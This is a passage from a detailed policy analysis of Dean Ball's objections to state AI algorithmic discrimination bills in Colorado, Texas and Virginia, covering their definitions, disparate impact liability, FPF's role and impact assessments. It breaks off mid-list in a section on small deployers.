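# The Foundation for American Innovation's case against state algorithmic discrimination bills

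## How the Colorado-style bills work and where they came from

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology policy think tank on the American right. From autumn 2024, one of its outside fellows, Dean W. Ball, argued at length against state bills on "algorithmic discrimination". The term means unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from the use of an AI system and disfavor people on the basis of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Colorado enacted the first such law in May 2024, and more than a dozen states considered similar bills in 2024 and 2025. Ball made most of his case in his own newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while his main job was at another organization, so it is not immediately clear whose case it was.

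That main job was a research fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In the *Quarterly Update, Q3 2024* (2024) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), executive director Zach Graves told supporters that the think tank had "recently welcomed" Ball as a non-resident senior fellow. Graves wrote this around the start of October, so the affiliation began in the summer or early autumn of 2024, after Colorado had passed its law and shortly before Ball's first essay on the Texas bill. In spring 2025 Ball left for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He returned to FAI as a senior fellow in August 2025, as FAI announced in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). Since July 2026 he has headed a new team on frontier AI policy at OpenAI. He wrote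 on FAI's site, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), that he would keep a non-resident post at the think tank.

Apart from Ball, no FAI writer appears to have published on these bills. FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q1 2025* (2025) covers the months when most of the bills were before legislatures. It lists about two dozen articles, on subjects from copyright to export controls, but none of the titles by other writers concerns the bills. FAI's site carried the opening of one of Ball's essays as *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), with a link to the newsletter for the rest. Nobody from FAI signed the letter against the Texas draft that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, though it had two dozen signatories, nearly all from free-market groups.

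FAI did work with state officials, though. Its *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024) reports that it co-hosted a panel in Austin with Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas bill's author, and that Graves and two colleagues joined the Virginia governor's task force on AI. Neither activity is an official position on the bills. The arguments that follow are Ball's unless otherwise attributed.

### A hiring tool under the Colorado AI Act

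Colorado replaced Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2026, before it took effect. It is still the text to understand first because it was the version other legislatures had available. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) explains it provision by provision. All three authors worked for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit whose own role in the bills is disputed, but their account is detailed and cites the relevant sections of the statute.

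Suppose a Denver trucking company with 300 employees buys software that scores job applications. Four hundred people apply for a dispatcher's job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top twenty applications and picks one applicant.

Whether the act covers this depends on two definitions. A "consequential decision" is one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Hiring a dispatcher qualifies. An AI system is "high-risk" if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is something an AI system generates that helps in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The recruiter chose the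 dispatcher, but the software is high-risk because its scores eliminated 380 applicants.

The phrase "substantial factor" was a compromise that satisfied neither industry nor civil rights groups. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a later survey of state bills, places it between a lower threshold, at which a system merely "facilitates" a decision, and a higher one, at which it must be the "controlling factor". Industry representatives feared that the lower threshold would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil rights groups feared that the higher one would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software gave the civil rights groups an example. It applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and a check of 391 employers found 18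 posted audit reports.

Colorado's act also excludes spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers, databases, video games and many other technologies, as well as chatbots that answer questions and are subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion no longer applies when a company uses the technology to make a consequential decision, or as a substantial factor in one. A spreadsheet with a formula that ranks applicants is therefore arguably covered, even though one that only holds their addresses is not.

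The software vendor is the "developer", the party that builds or substantially modifies the system. It must give the trucking company a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones. It must also document the kinds of data used to train the software, the software's known limitations, how the vendor tested it for performance and discrimination, what the vendor did to reduce the risk, and how a customer should use and monitor it. The vendor must post a summary on its website. If it learns that the software has caused algorithmic discrimination, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, it must tell the state attorney general and every customer it knows of within ninety days.

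The trucking company, the "deployer", has more duties because it uses the system on actual people. It must first have a risk management policy and program that names the people and procedures responsible for catching discrimination. The policy must be reasonable by the standard of a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, adjusted for the company's size. The company must also write an algorithmic impact assessment, and redo it every year and within ninety days of a substantial change to the software. The assessment covers the system's purpose and intended uses, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps against it, the system's input data and outputs, the measures of performance, what the company tells applicants, and how it monitors the results. The company must keep these records for at least three years after it stops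 using the system. It must also check once a year that the software is not discriminating, and report to the attorney general within ninety days if it finds that it is.

By the time the software scores the applicants, the company must have told them that it is using the software, what the software is for and how to reach someone. It must then give each of the 380 applicants the ranking eliminated a statement of the main reasons, how much the software contributed, what kind of data it processed and where the data came from. Rejected applicants can correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision. A human must review the appeal if that is technically feasible and in the applicant's interest.

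The bills also impose a general duty on developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Suppose the software marks down gaps in employment, and women who took time off to raise children score lower as a result, though nobody intended it. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice like this can be unlawful because it harms a protected group, even without proof of intent, unless the employer can justify it. Rice and colleagues read Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination as covering both disparate impact and deliberate discrimination. They also think the word "unlawful" in the definition may indicate that the sponsor meant to clarify existing civil rights law for AI rather than expand it.

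Under the Colorado act, the trucking company would breach its duty of care only if it had not been careful enough, so a bad result alone would not put it in breach. Other bills of the period, such as California's AB 2930, would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. In Colorado, a company that had met the act's other requirements would be presumed to have taken enough care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption. The documents the act requires would therefore also serve as evidence in the company's defense.

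Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the rejected dispatcher cannot sue under it. A company facing an enforcement action has a defense if it found and fixed the violation itself and follows the NIST framework or a recognized equivalent. The attorney general may also write rules to implement the act.

The exemptions are limited. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees are exempt from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website disclosure if they do not train the system on their own data, but they still have the duty of care and the duties toward applicants. Banks and insurers that are already subject to comparable rules on algorithms are largely exempt, as are systems that a federal agency has approved. Nobody has to disclose trade secrets. A deployer that modifies a system enough to create a new foreseeable risk of discrimination also takes on the developer's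 duties.

Other states changed Colorado's model. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (HB 2094, 2025) treats an AI output as a substantial factor only if it is the "principal basis" of the decision, meaning the decision is made without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. If a recruiter seriously read all 400 files, the trucking company would probably fall outside Virginia's bill, but not clearly outside Colorado's act.

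### Ball's account of the origin

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the European Union was regulating AI too early and that Washington would not follow. Ball replied the same week with an essay in Hyperdimensional, "The EU AI Act is Coming to America", arguing that the states were already following the EU. He opens by saying that "more than a dozen" states are "implementing" such laws, which is an overstatement. Only Colorado had passed one, and Ball's own list of pending measures includes ten states, two of which did not yet have a bill.

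Ball traces the bills to academics, journalists and activists who, from about 2015 to 2022, treated discrimination as the main danger of AI. Their examples included facial recognition that led to false arrests and hiring algorithms that passed over women or older people. The Biden administration adopted this concern in a series of policy documents. Meanwhile, after Congress failed to pass a federal privacy law, American states had modeled their own laws on Europe's privacy regulation, which had also created a profession of consultants who wrote the required assessments. By Ball's account, the same community then settled on the same plan for AI, in which the European Union would pass a comprehensive law and the states would follow with similar but narrower ones.

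The short history is about FPF and its Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a forum of state lawmakers. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, from autumn 2024, Ball had named four members of the group's steering committee who introduced what he called "strikingly similar bills" within a year:

| Legislator | State | Bill | Fate by autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Maldonado | Virginia | HB 747 | Did not pass |
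| Robert Rodriguez | Colorado | SB 205 | Became law |
| James Maroney | Connecticut | SB 2 | Did not pass |
| Giovanni Capriglione | Texas | Draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Not yet introduced |

In February, Ball wrote that nearly everyone on the committee had introduced such a bill. The bills had the same mechanisms and often identical wording. FPF staff had written "broadly supportive" op-eds about them, and legislators had publicly thanked the staff. Ball lists Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among FPF's corporate members, and says that nearly all the big technology companies and many Fortune 500 firms fund the working group. He says he is not claiming that any of them support the bills.

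Ball's accusation against FPF changed over four months. In autumn 2024 he wrote that FPF had "spearheaded" the effort and that the core of the Texas bill was the drafting work of a "well-funded, sophisticated organization". In January 2025, in the essay that FAI posted, he wrote that the Texas bill "comes out of" a working group convened by FPF, which he now called "a progressive non-profit". In February he wrote that it was "impossible to say who 'led' the creation of these bills", though he found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral. His evidence supports only this last claim, which is much weaker than the first.

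### The European wording

On the European side Ball has texts to show. His best exhibit is the list of systems that escape the high-risk label even though they operate in a sensitive field. These are the four exemptions in the EU AI Act, as Ball quotes them, and in the bill that Virginia's legislature passed:

| EU AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | "perform a narrow procedural task" |
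| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" |
| "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", if the system is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review | "detect any decision-making patterns or any deviations from pre-existing decision-making patterns" |
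| "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to the uses in the act's list of high-risk fields | "perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision" |

Virginia's four exemptions are too similar to the European ones to have been drafted independently. They appear in the same order, two match word for word, and the other two differ only where Virginia had to fit its own vocabulary or chose to drop a condition. The dropped condition matters a little because it makes Virginia's text more lenient. In Europe, a tool that flags odd past decisions loses the exemption if it is meant to override them without proper human review, a limit that Virginia's text omits.

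According to Rice and colleagues' summary, Colorado's act has only two of these exemptions, one for narrow procedural tasks and one for detecting patterns. Virginia's drafters must therefore have taken the rest from the European text or from another document that drew on it.

Other parallels are looser. Both the EU act and the state bills sort AI uses by risk and require suppliers to document their systems so that users can write assessments. The European assessment concerns fundamental rights in general and must cover the affected groups, the specific risks of harm, human oversight and the plan for when things go wrong. Virginia's must cover purpose, foreseeable discrimination, data, transparency and monitoring. Ball grants that the two are "not precisely the same". Fortune (2025), which had no stake in the argument, reported in January that the Texas and Colorado measures "arguably draw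 heavily" on the EU act in their approach.

The EU's AI Act was one of several sources for the bills, so Ball's description of them as "importations of major parts of the AI Act" is fair for parts of them. In their September survey, Rice and colleagues trace the phrase about "legal or similarly significant" effects to Europe's older privacy regulation, from which state privacy laws had already taken it. They trace the usual definition of AI to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In their brief on Colorado, they find the "technically feasible" limit on appeals in a 2023 California bill. The benchmark for risk management is American and federal, as is disparate impact, which Ball himself lists among the bills' "American center-left quirks". He also points out that the duty of care, with its threat of negligence liability, goes beyond European law, since the EU had just backed away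 from its own proposal on AI liability.

### What FPF did

The shared wording does not show who drafted the bills. It could have come from an FPF model bill or from legislators copying each other, as they often do. FPF's own account supports the second explanation. Its July 2024 brief describes the Colorado act as closely following the framework that Senator Maroney had established in Connecticut's SB 2, and the September survey also traces "substantial factor" to SB 2, before Colorado adopted it. Colorado went beyond the Connecticut bill by requiring developers to alert the attorney general to credible reports of discrimination, a duty industry objected to. FPF has a stake in this account, but it wrote it before the public dispute over its role began, and anyone can check the bills' texts.

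The legislators worked together openly. On April 18, 2024, three weeks before Colorado's legislature passed its act, Rodriguez, Maroney, Capriglione and Maldonado appeared at a public forum with colleagues from Alaska and Georgia to discuss "bipartisan state-level efforts and coordination" on AI. Ball is right that the resemblance between the bills was not a coincidence and that the effort crossed party lines, since Capriglione is a Republican.

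FPF's part in it is less clear. Ball reported in February 2025 that the organization "now disclaims any involvement or coordination in these bills". If the denial was that broad, FPF's own September survey contradicts it. The survey states that FPF "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" and "helped convene" the working group. That engagement could have been anything from answering questions about definitions to supplying paragraphs of bill text. Ball could find little about who else took part in the group, and cites no draft, email or participant that would show what FPF did.

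On January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky defended the work by calling FPF a "neutral facilitator". *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, an article on R Street's site, describes the exchange and a complaint by Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, who also raised FPF's public funding. The article also contains evidence that the campaign for the bills was not purely progressive. Workday, a large maker of human resources software that was being sued over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool, endorsed the working group's efforts, while consumer groups disliked the bills because companies could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review".

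On February 25, 2025, about two weeks after Ball's essay, Polonetsky announced that FPF was ending its engagement with the working group. He said FPF wanted people to keep seeing it as politically neutral. By then the bills no longer depended on FPF as a convener. Virginia's legislature had passed HB 2094, and Capriglione's bill, HB 1709, was before the Texas House.

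## Objections to the bills' legal reach, with Texas as the main case

Ball examined the Texas bill more closely than any other, and returned to it when the text changed. Representative Capriglione emailed a 41-page draft of his *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* to stakeholders on October 28, 2024, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. Ball attacked the draft that autumn in the Hyperdimensional essay "California, Hold My Beer". Capriglione filed a revision as House Bill 1709 shortly before Christmas. Ball responded with "Texas Plows Ahead", and the Foundation for American Innovation posted the essay's opening on January 2, 2025.

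Ball welcomed several of the revisions but thought HB 1709 kept "most of the fundamental flaws" of the draft. These changes bear most directly on his objections:

| Provision | Draft, October 2024 | HB 1709, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | "unlawful differential treatment or impact" | "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification" |
| Influence on a decision that triggers the duties | "Contributing factor": intended for consideration, alone or with other criteria, or to overrule other factors | "Substantial factor": considered, likely to alter the outcome, and weighed more heavily than any other factor |
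| Inferring emotions | Ban on any system capable of it without the person's express consent | No ban |
| Inferring race, sex or beliefs from biometric data | Ban on any system capable of it | Ban on systems with that specific purpose |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Only over prohibited uses, and without damages | None |
| Fine for each uncured violation of the ordinary duties | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |

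Ball calculated that under the higher fines, an employer with seven AI hiring tools and no impact assessments could owe between $350,000 and $1.4 million. He did not account for the thirty days' written notice that the attorney general must give a company under both texts. The attorney general cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. An employer that "did not know about the law", as in Ball's example, could write the missing assessments and pay nothing.

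### Liability without intent

Ball's main legal objection was that a company could be liable for discrimination it never intended. In the first essay he wrote that algorithmic discrimination would exist "purely if a differential impact on a protected group can be shown". He is right that liability would not require intent, but wrong that a differential impact alone would be enough.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, describes the case in *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*. At a North Carolina power plant, Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for every job above the lowest tier. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants, largely because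 of the state's history of unequal schooling, and the requirements had nothing to do with the work. A unanimous Court held that the company had violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whatever its motives. Courts later turned the ruling into a three-step test, and Congress wrote the standards into the statute in 1991.

Suppose that half of the trucking company's 400 applicants are women, that they are as qualified as the men, and that the hiring software puts four women and sixteen men in the top twenty because it marks down applicants with gaps in employment. The women must first show a statistically significant disparity, usually one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a hundred times, so they would meet this requirement. If the software had picked seven women and thirteen men, the women would probably have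 failed, because chance produces a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Even after the women show a differential effect, the company can defend the practice. It wins if it proves that penalizing gaps is related to how well dispatchers do the job, unless the women show that another method would serve the company as well with less harm to them.

Both Texas texts incorporate this whole test, because they define algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" and "in violation of the laws of this state or federal law". Ball quotes the definitions in full but ignores those words in his discussion. He also does not mention that both texts contain the same presumption of reasonable care as Colorado's act. The presumption is clumsy, since the duties required to earn it include the duty of care itself, but a court would probably grant it to anyone who had done the required paperwork.

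Ball made a better argument in January. Capriglione had removed the word "impact" from the definition, but Ball pointed out that this changed little, because several of the laws the definition refers to already prohibit disparate impact. He added that the bill would not make sense without that doctrine, because if only deliberate discrimination counted, companies would be writing long documents to say that they did not mean to discriminate. This is mostly right, though testing can also reveal that a model is using race or sex directly without its owner's knowledge.

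Defenders of disparate impact liability agree that it is essential and want to keep it for that reason. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the Leadership Conference, Bains argues that laws against intentional discrimination seldom reach AI because few people design a system to discriminate. Liability for results gives developers a reason to test for bias before anyone sues. Another chapter of the report, *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. In another case, SafeRent's tenant-screening software ignored housing vouchers that would have paid about 73% of the rent. Black and Hispanic renters hold a disproportionate share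 of these vouchers. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million.

A case in the same chapter shows why companies find the doctrine hard to plan around. An independent monitor found that the lender Upstart approved Black applicants at lower rates, and proposed a less discriminatory model. Upstart refused because the change would make its predictions less accurate, though the monitor thought the loss was too small to matter. A state bill that merely refers to "unlawful" discrimination does not settle how much accuracy a business has to give up.

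The Mobley and SafeRent cases arose under existing law, which supports the critics' case. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, called the Texas bill a "third layer of regulation" on top of federal and state civil rights law. Kim and Eisler (2026) give this argument a firmer basis in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. They are law professors who support stronger enforcement, but they think existing law is better suited to algorithmic decisions than to human ones.

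An algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently at different times. Anyone with access to the algorithm can run it again with altered inputs and measure the difference. That consistency also helps plaintiffs meet the legal requirement to identify a particular practice. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action against Wal-Mart because the alleged discrimination came from thousands of managers using their own discretion. By contrast, the court in Mobley's case called Workday's system a "unified policy". Even a chatbot with some randomness in its answers shows stable patterns across many applicants. Kim and Eisler cite a study that found consistent racial and gender disparities when language models scored about 361,000 résumés.

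Few such lawsuits have succeeded. Kim and Eisler attribute this to applicants often not knowing that an algorithm rejected them and being unable to see how it treated everyone else. They propose fictitious test applicants, mandatory reporting of outcomes by protected group, and a right for regulators to audit aggregate results. Their argument supports Ball's view that new liability is unnecessary, but they call for disclosures that HB 1709 did not require. The bill required notices only for systems meant to interact with consumers, which may leave out software that scores applications in the background. Its impact assessments had to discuss the risk of discrimination but did not have to report results by race or sex.

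The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as possible. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose, which would be a much easier defense for the trucking company. The opinion doesn't change the statute, and private and state-law claims survive, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. But if courts adopted the opinion's reasoning, bills that borrow their definition of discrimination from federal law would also prohibit less.

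### Which uses would count

Ball also argued that businesses could not tell which of their uses of AI the bills covered. His example in the first essay is an electrician who uses a language model to write bids, answer customers or diagnose faults. If such uses could even plausibly affect a customer's access to a service, he expected many businesses to do the paperwork to be safe.

Most electricians would have been exempt, because both the Texas draft and HB 1709 exclude small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them. Ball puts the limit very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue. The draft might have covered a large electrical contractor, because its list of consequential decisions included "electricity services". HB 1709 replaced this with "residential utility services", which fits a power company much better than an electrical contractor.

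In the January essay, Ball lists seven uses of AI in hiring that he thinks HB 1709 would cover: writing the job description, placing advertisements, blocking bots, filtering applications, scheduling interviews, extracting information from résumés and setting the salary. He uses these examples to argue that the bill treats decisions as rare events, when people and software make them all day.

Filtering and salary-setting clearly fit the bill's definition of a substantial factor if the employer relies mainly on the software. The job description and an interview calendar do not, since nobody weighs them against other factors when choosing an applicant. A bot filter could count if it locked out a real person. In Hyperdimensional in February 2025, Ball asked whether using ChatGPT to filter résumés would be a substantial factor, and answered "Maybe!" Under HB 1709 this is one of the easier cases,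 because when no human reads an applicant's résumé, no other factor outweighs the software's output.

His advertising example is better. Suppose a social media platform's algorithm shows a job listing mostly to young men. The employer did not build the algorithm and may not know what it did, but it chose to advertise there. HB 1709 defines "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", which could describe the platform, the employer or both. The harm is also plausible, since in 2022 the Justice Department settled a case with Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements, its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

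Ball missed a larger problem in HB 1709. A consequential decision is one that affects a "consumer", and the filed bill's definition of that word excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context", an exclusion the draft did not have. Read literally, the exclusion could remove job applicants from a bill that lists employment among the decisions it covers. A court might well have given more weight to the explicit mention of employment, but an employer reading the bill in January 2025 could not have known that it would.

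Ball complained, correctly, that the draft left "substantial factor" undefined, but the draft's duties depended on "contributing factor", which it defined broadly. Ball applauded the narrower test in HB 1709. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that wanted a tougher bill, thought the change ruined the bill. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) reports that he feared the rubber-stamping that civil rights groups had warned of. The new test does encourage this, because an employer can say that its recruiter's judgment weighed more than the score, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

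Colorado had the same dispute and could not resolve it. In December 2024, Champoux asked the state's AI task force, on behalf of technology and business groups, to tighten the definitions of "substantial factor" and three other terms (*Proposals to Improve SB24-205*). In its final *Report and Recommendations* (January 30, 2025), the task force listed "substantial factor" among the issues with "firm disagreement on approach". It had said in its *Draft AI Impact Task Force Recommendations* that it was "unable to make substantive recommendations" on these issues. Privacy Daily reported in *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) that industry and public interest groups also disagreed strongly about what companies should have to do to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

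Ball concluded that Colorado "does not know how to implement this law". The report doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the groups were arguing over how many systems the law should cover, and they could disagree about that even if they understood what it already covered. Still, a company had to decide whether to prepare for a definition that the legislature might soon rewrite.

### Banned capabilities

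Ball most clearly proved his objection to the draft's prohibited uses. One section banned any AI system that "infers, or is capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent, regardless of its purpose. Any competent chatbot can tell that an email is angry, and the ban applied to that capability even if nobody used it. A user could consent to the analysis of his own messages, but not on behalf of a colleague whose email he pastes in.

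Another section applied the same wording to systems that could infer race, sex, political opinions or religious beliefs from biometric identifiers. The draft did not define "biometric identifier", so Ball relied on a Federal Trade Commission statement that treats voice recordings as biometric information. On that reading, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could listen to a speaker's voice, would break the law because it could tell from Ball's voice that he is a man. A narrower definition might have exempted GPT-4o from this section, but the emotion ban would still have applied. Ball called the result an accidental ban on at least one leading model, and possibly on all language models.

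Capriglione fixed both provisions in HB 1709 by dropping the emotion ban and limiting the other provision to systems developed or deployed "with the specific purpose" of inferring sensitive attributes. He also defined biometric identifiers as eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. In January, Meyer reported that critics thought HB 1709 might outlaw GPT-4o, but the bill no longer contained the wording that had first prompted that warning.

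HB 1709 kept the "capable of" language in one place, a ban on any AI system capable of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general image generator may be able to produce such pictures even if its developer forbids them and filters the output. Fines for prohibited uses ran from $80,000 to $200,000 per violation. Scherer, who largely supported the bill, thought this ban raised free-speech concerns. Ball's January essay does not discuss the ban, although it has the same defect he had found in the draft.

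### The council and the open-source exemption

Both versions created a Texas AI Council, attached to the governor's office, that could adopt rules including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". Ball called it the most powerful AI regulator in America and predicted that special interests would capture it. He thought "ethical" was so vague that the council could do "whatever it wishes".

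The text supports some of this fear. Neither version defines "ethical", and in the draft the council's purposes included ensuring that AI development in Texas was "safe, ethical, and in the public interest". But the council could make only rules "necessary to administer its duties" and consistent with state law, and in HB 1709 those duties became mostly advisory. The council was to look for gaps in existing law, recommend changes to the legislature and advise state agencies. Ball lists the council among the bodies that could enforce HB 1709, but the bill gave that job to the attorney general, with a smaller role for licensing agencies. Giving a mostly advisory council the power to make rules on ethics was poor drafting, and nobody could be sure how far a future council would take that power.

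Ball found it funny that the council would investigate technology companies for censorship. He expected the bill itself to cause "mass censorship", because developers afraid of liability would stop their models from saying anything offensive. This is a stretch, because the duty of care concerned discrimination by high-risk AI systems in decisions such as those about jobs or loans, not rude answers from a chatbot.

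His argument about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, modify and run, was stronger. The exemption applied only if nobody deployed the model as a high-risk AI system and the developer had taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody could do so without substantial modifications. An employer can make an open language model rank résumés just by prompting it, and the developer cannot prevent this and usually cannot find out about it. A license forbidding such uses might have counted as a reasonable step, but the bill did not specify, and the developer could still have lost the exemption if a single employer ignored the license.

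HB 1709 narrowed the exemption. The draft had required an open-source license and public weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The filed bill added a definition that also required the developer to give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many developers publish weights without that information, so they would not have qualified for the exemption.

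Ball overstated the bill's reach when he told open-source developers that "every provision, including the liability" would probably apply to them. The developer's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", and someone who posts a general-purpose model online usually has no contract with the employer who downloads it. An employer who turned the model into a hiring tool would also have taken on a developer's duties. These limits would have helped in court, but a volunteer would still have had to hire a lawyer to find out whether they applied.

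### SB 1047 and the sponsor's case

In both essays Ball compared the Texas bill, HB 1709, with California's SB 1047, the most debated AI bill of 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers to use reasonable care to prevent harms of more than $500 million, and it applied only to models that cost over $100 million. HB 1709 used the same reasonable care standard without a cost or damage threshold. It covered deployers and distributors such as cloud providers as well as developers, and its council had wider rulemaking powers than the regulator in the California bill. Ball therefore called HB 1709 "by far, the most aggressive AI regulation" with a serious chance of becoming law in America.

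The comparison with SB 1047 is fair as a count of the companies affected, since SB 1047 concerned a handful of laboratories, while HB 1709 could reach a large hospital chain or a bank. But describing the liability as covering "any AI model regardless of size or cost" is misleading, because the duty of care arose only when a system was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. HB 1709 is closer to the Colorado AI Act. The Texas bill added the prohibited uses, the council and the duties for distributors, but it exempted small businesses entirely and required a system to have more influence on a decision.

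Those differences were part of Capriglione's case for the draft, which he presented as more business-friendly than the Colorado law and the Connecticut bill, according to MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors*. Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence* reports that when he filed HB 1709, he argued that Texas should approach the technology with "necessary care" and embrace innovation while protecting public trust and privacy. In Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*, he called the bill a "proactive approach". Some of HB 1709's provisions supported his case. Companies could test AI systems for up to 36 months in a "sandbox" with lighter rules, which even Ball liked, and the bill offered grants for training workers. It also overrode local rules on high-risk AI systems,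 so companies would not face different rules in each Texas city.

Ball doubted that Republicans would accept this as a model for conservative states, given Trump's promise of deregulation. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, later praised Capriglione's work in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, commending the regulatory certainty, the sandbox and the protection against expensive lawsuits. But HB 149 was much narrower than HB 1709, the bill it replaced, so this praise does not extend to the provisions Ball had attacked.

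## Objections to impact assessments and their cost

Better drafting could have fixed many of the faults Ball found in the Texas bill, but his objection to algorithmic impact assessments applied to every state's version, because they were the bills' main requirement for businesses that use AI. He made this objection in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in Hyperdimensional. It was probably published on December 6, 2024, when Ball posted on Bluesky that America was "charging into an AI policy regime" that would slow the adoption of AI. The essay quotes the Colorado AI Act throughout, so it is fair to check his argument against that law.

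### The bank and the dentist

Ball begins with a case that he thinks favors the bills. A bank trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay on time. The loan records contain traces of past discrimination, which the model may learn. Until 1974, for instance, a lender could refuse a woman a loan if no man co-signed it. Introducing the system already takes the bank a lot of time and money, and banks are used to regulators, so Ball accepts that a compulsory pause to check the data would do little harm.

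He had used a similar example of a bank earlier in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, to ask whether anyone would compare the model with the loan officers it replaced. He thought this was the only coherent test, since a model with some bias could still be fairer than the loan officers. Colorado's act does not require this comparison, so a bank could complete the whole assessment and still not know whether its applicants were better off.

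Ball's second case is a small dental practice in 2026. The owner gives a general-purpose AI model some routine forms and a few made-up patient records, and asks it to automate her paperwork. Within a minute the model has filled in the forms and written software that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%. Without being asked, it has also built a statistical model of each patient's future dental needs, and a pricing model that it estimates would raise revenue by 11% to 14%.

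Ball concludes that the dentist probably has to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan, because new prices could affect what some protected group pays for care. The assessment has to state the system's purpose and intended uses, but she won't know what the model can do or which of its ideas she will adopt until she has used it, and she may have to write the assessment before she can use it. Ball adds that if she asks the model to write the documents, that use might need an assessment too.

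The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) avoids much of this dilemma. Its duties apply only to consequential decisions, and filling in an invoice is not a decision about a patient. The pricing model is covered only once the dentist uses it to set what patients pay, and by then she knows its purpose. The assessment has to cover only what she reasonably knows or can find out. Only a very strained reading would require a separate assessment for her compliance documents, because a risk plan is not a decision about any patient. Ball also calls the assessment a "report to the government", but in Colorado it would stay in the dentist's files unless the attorney general asked for it.

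Two parts of his complaint are still valid. The act allows testing before a system goes into use, but not "testing conducted under real-world conditions", so the dentist could try the new prices on old records but not on next week's patients. The rules on updating assessments also suit general-purpose models poorly. A deployer must write a new assessment when somebody changes the system in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. If the dentist starts using the same model to decide who may pay in installments, she has a new high-risk use but has not changed the model. The act does not make clear whether her existing assessment would be enough.

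Ball's essay also leaves out Colorado's relief for deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees. A practice that small needs no assessment if it meets these conditions:

- It does not train the system on its own data, and the system does not go on learning from that data.
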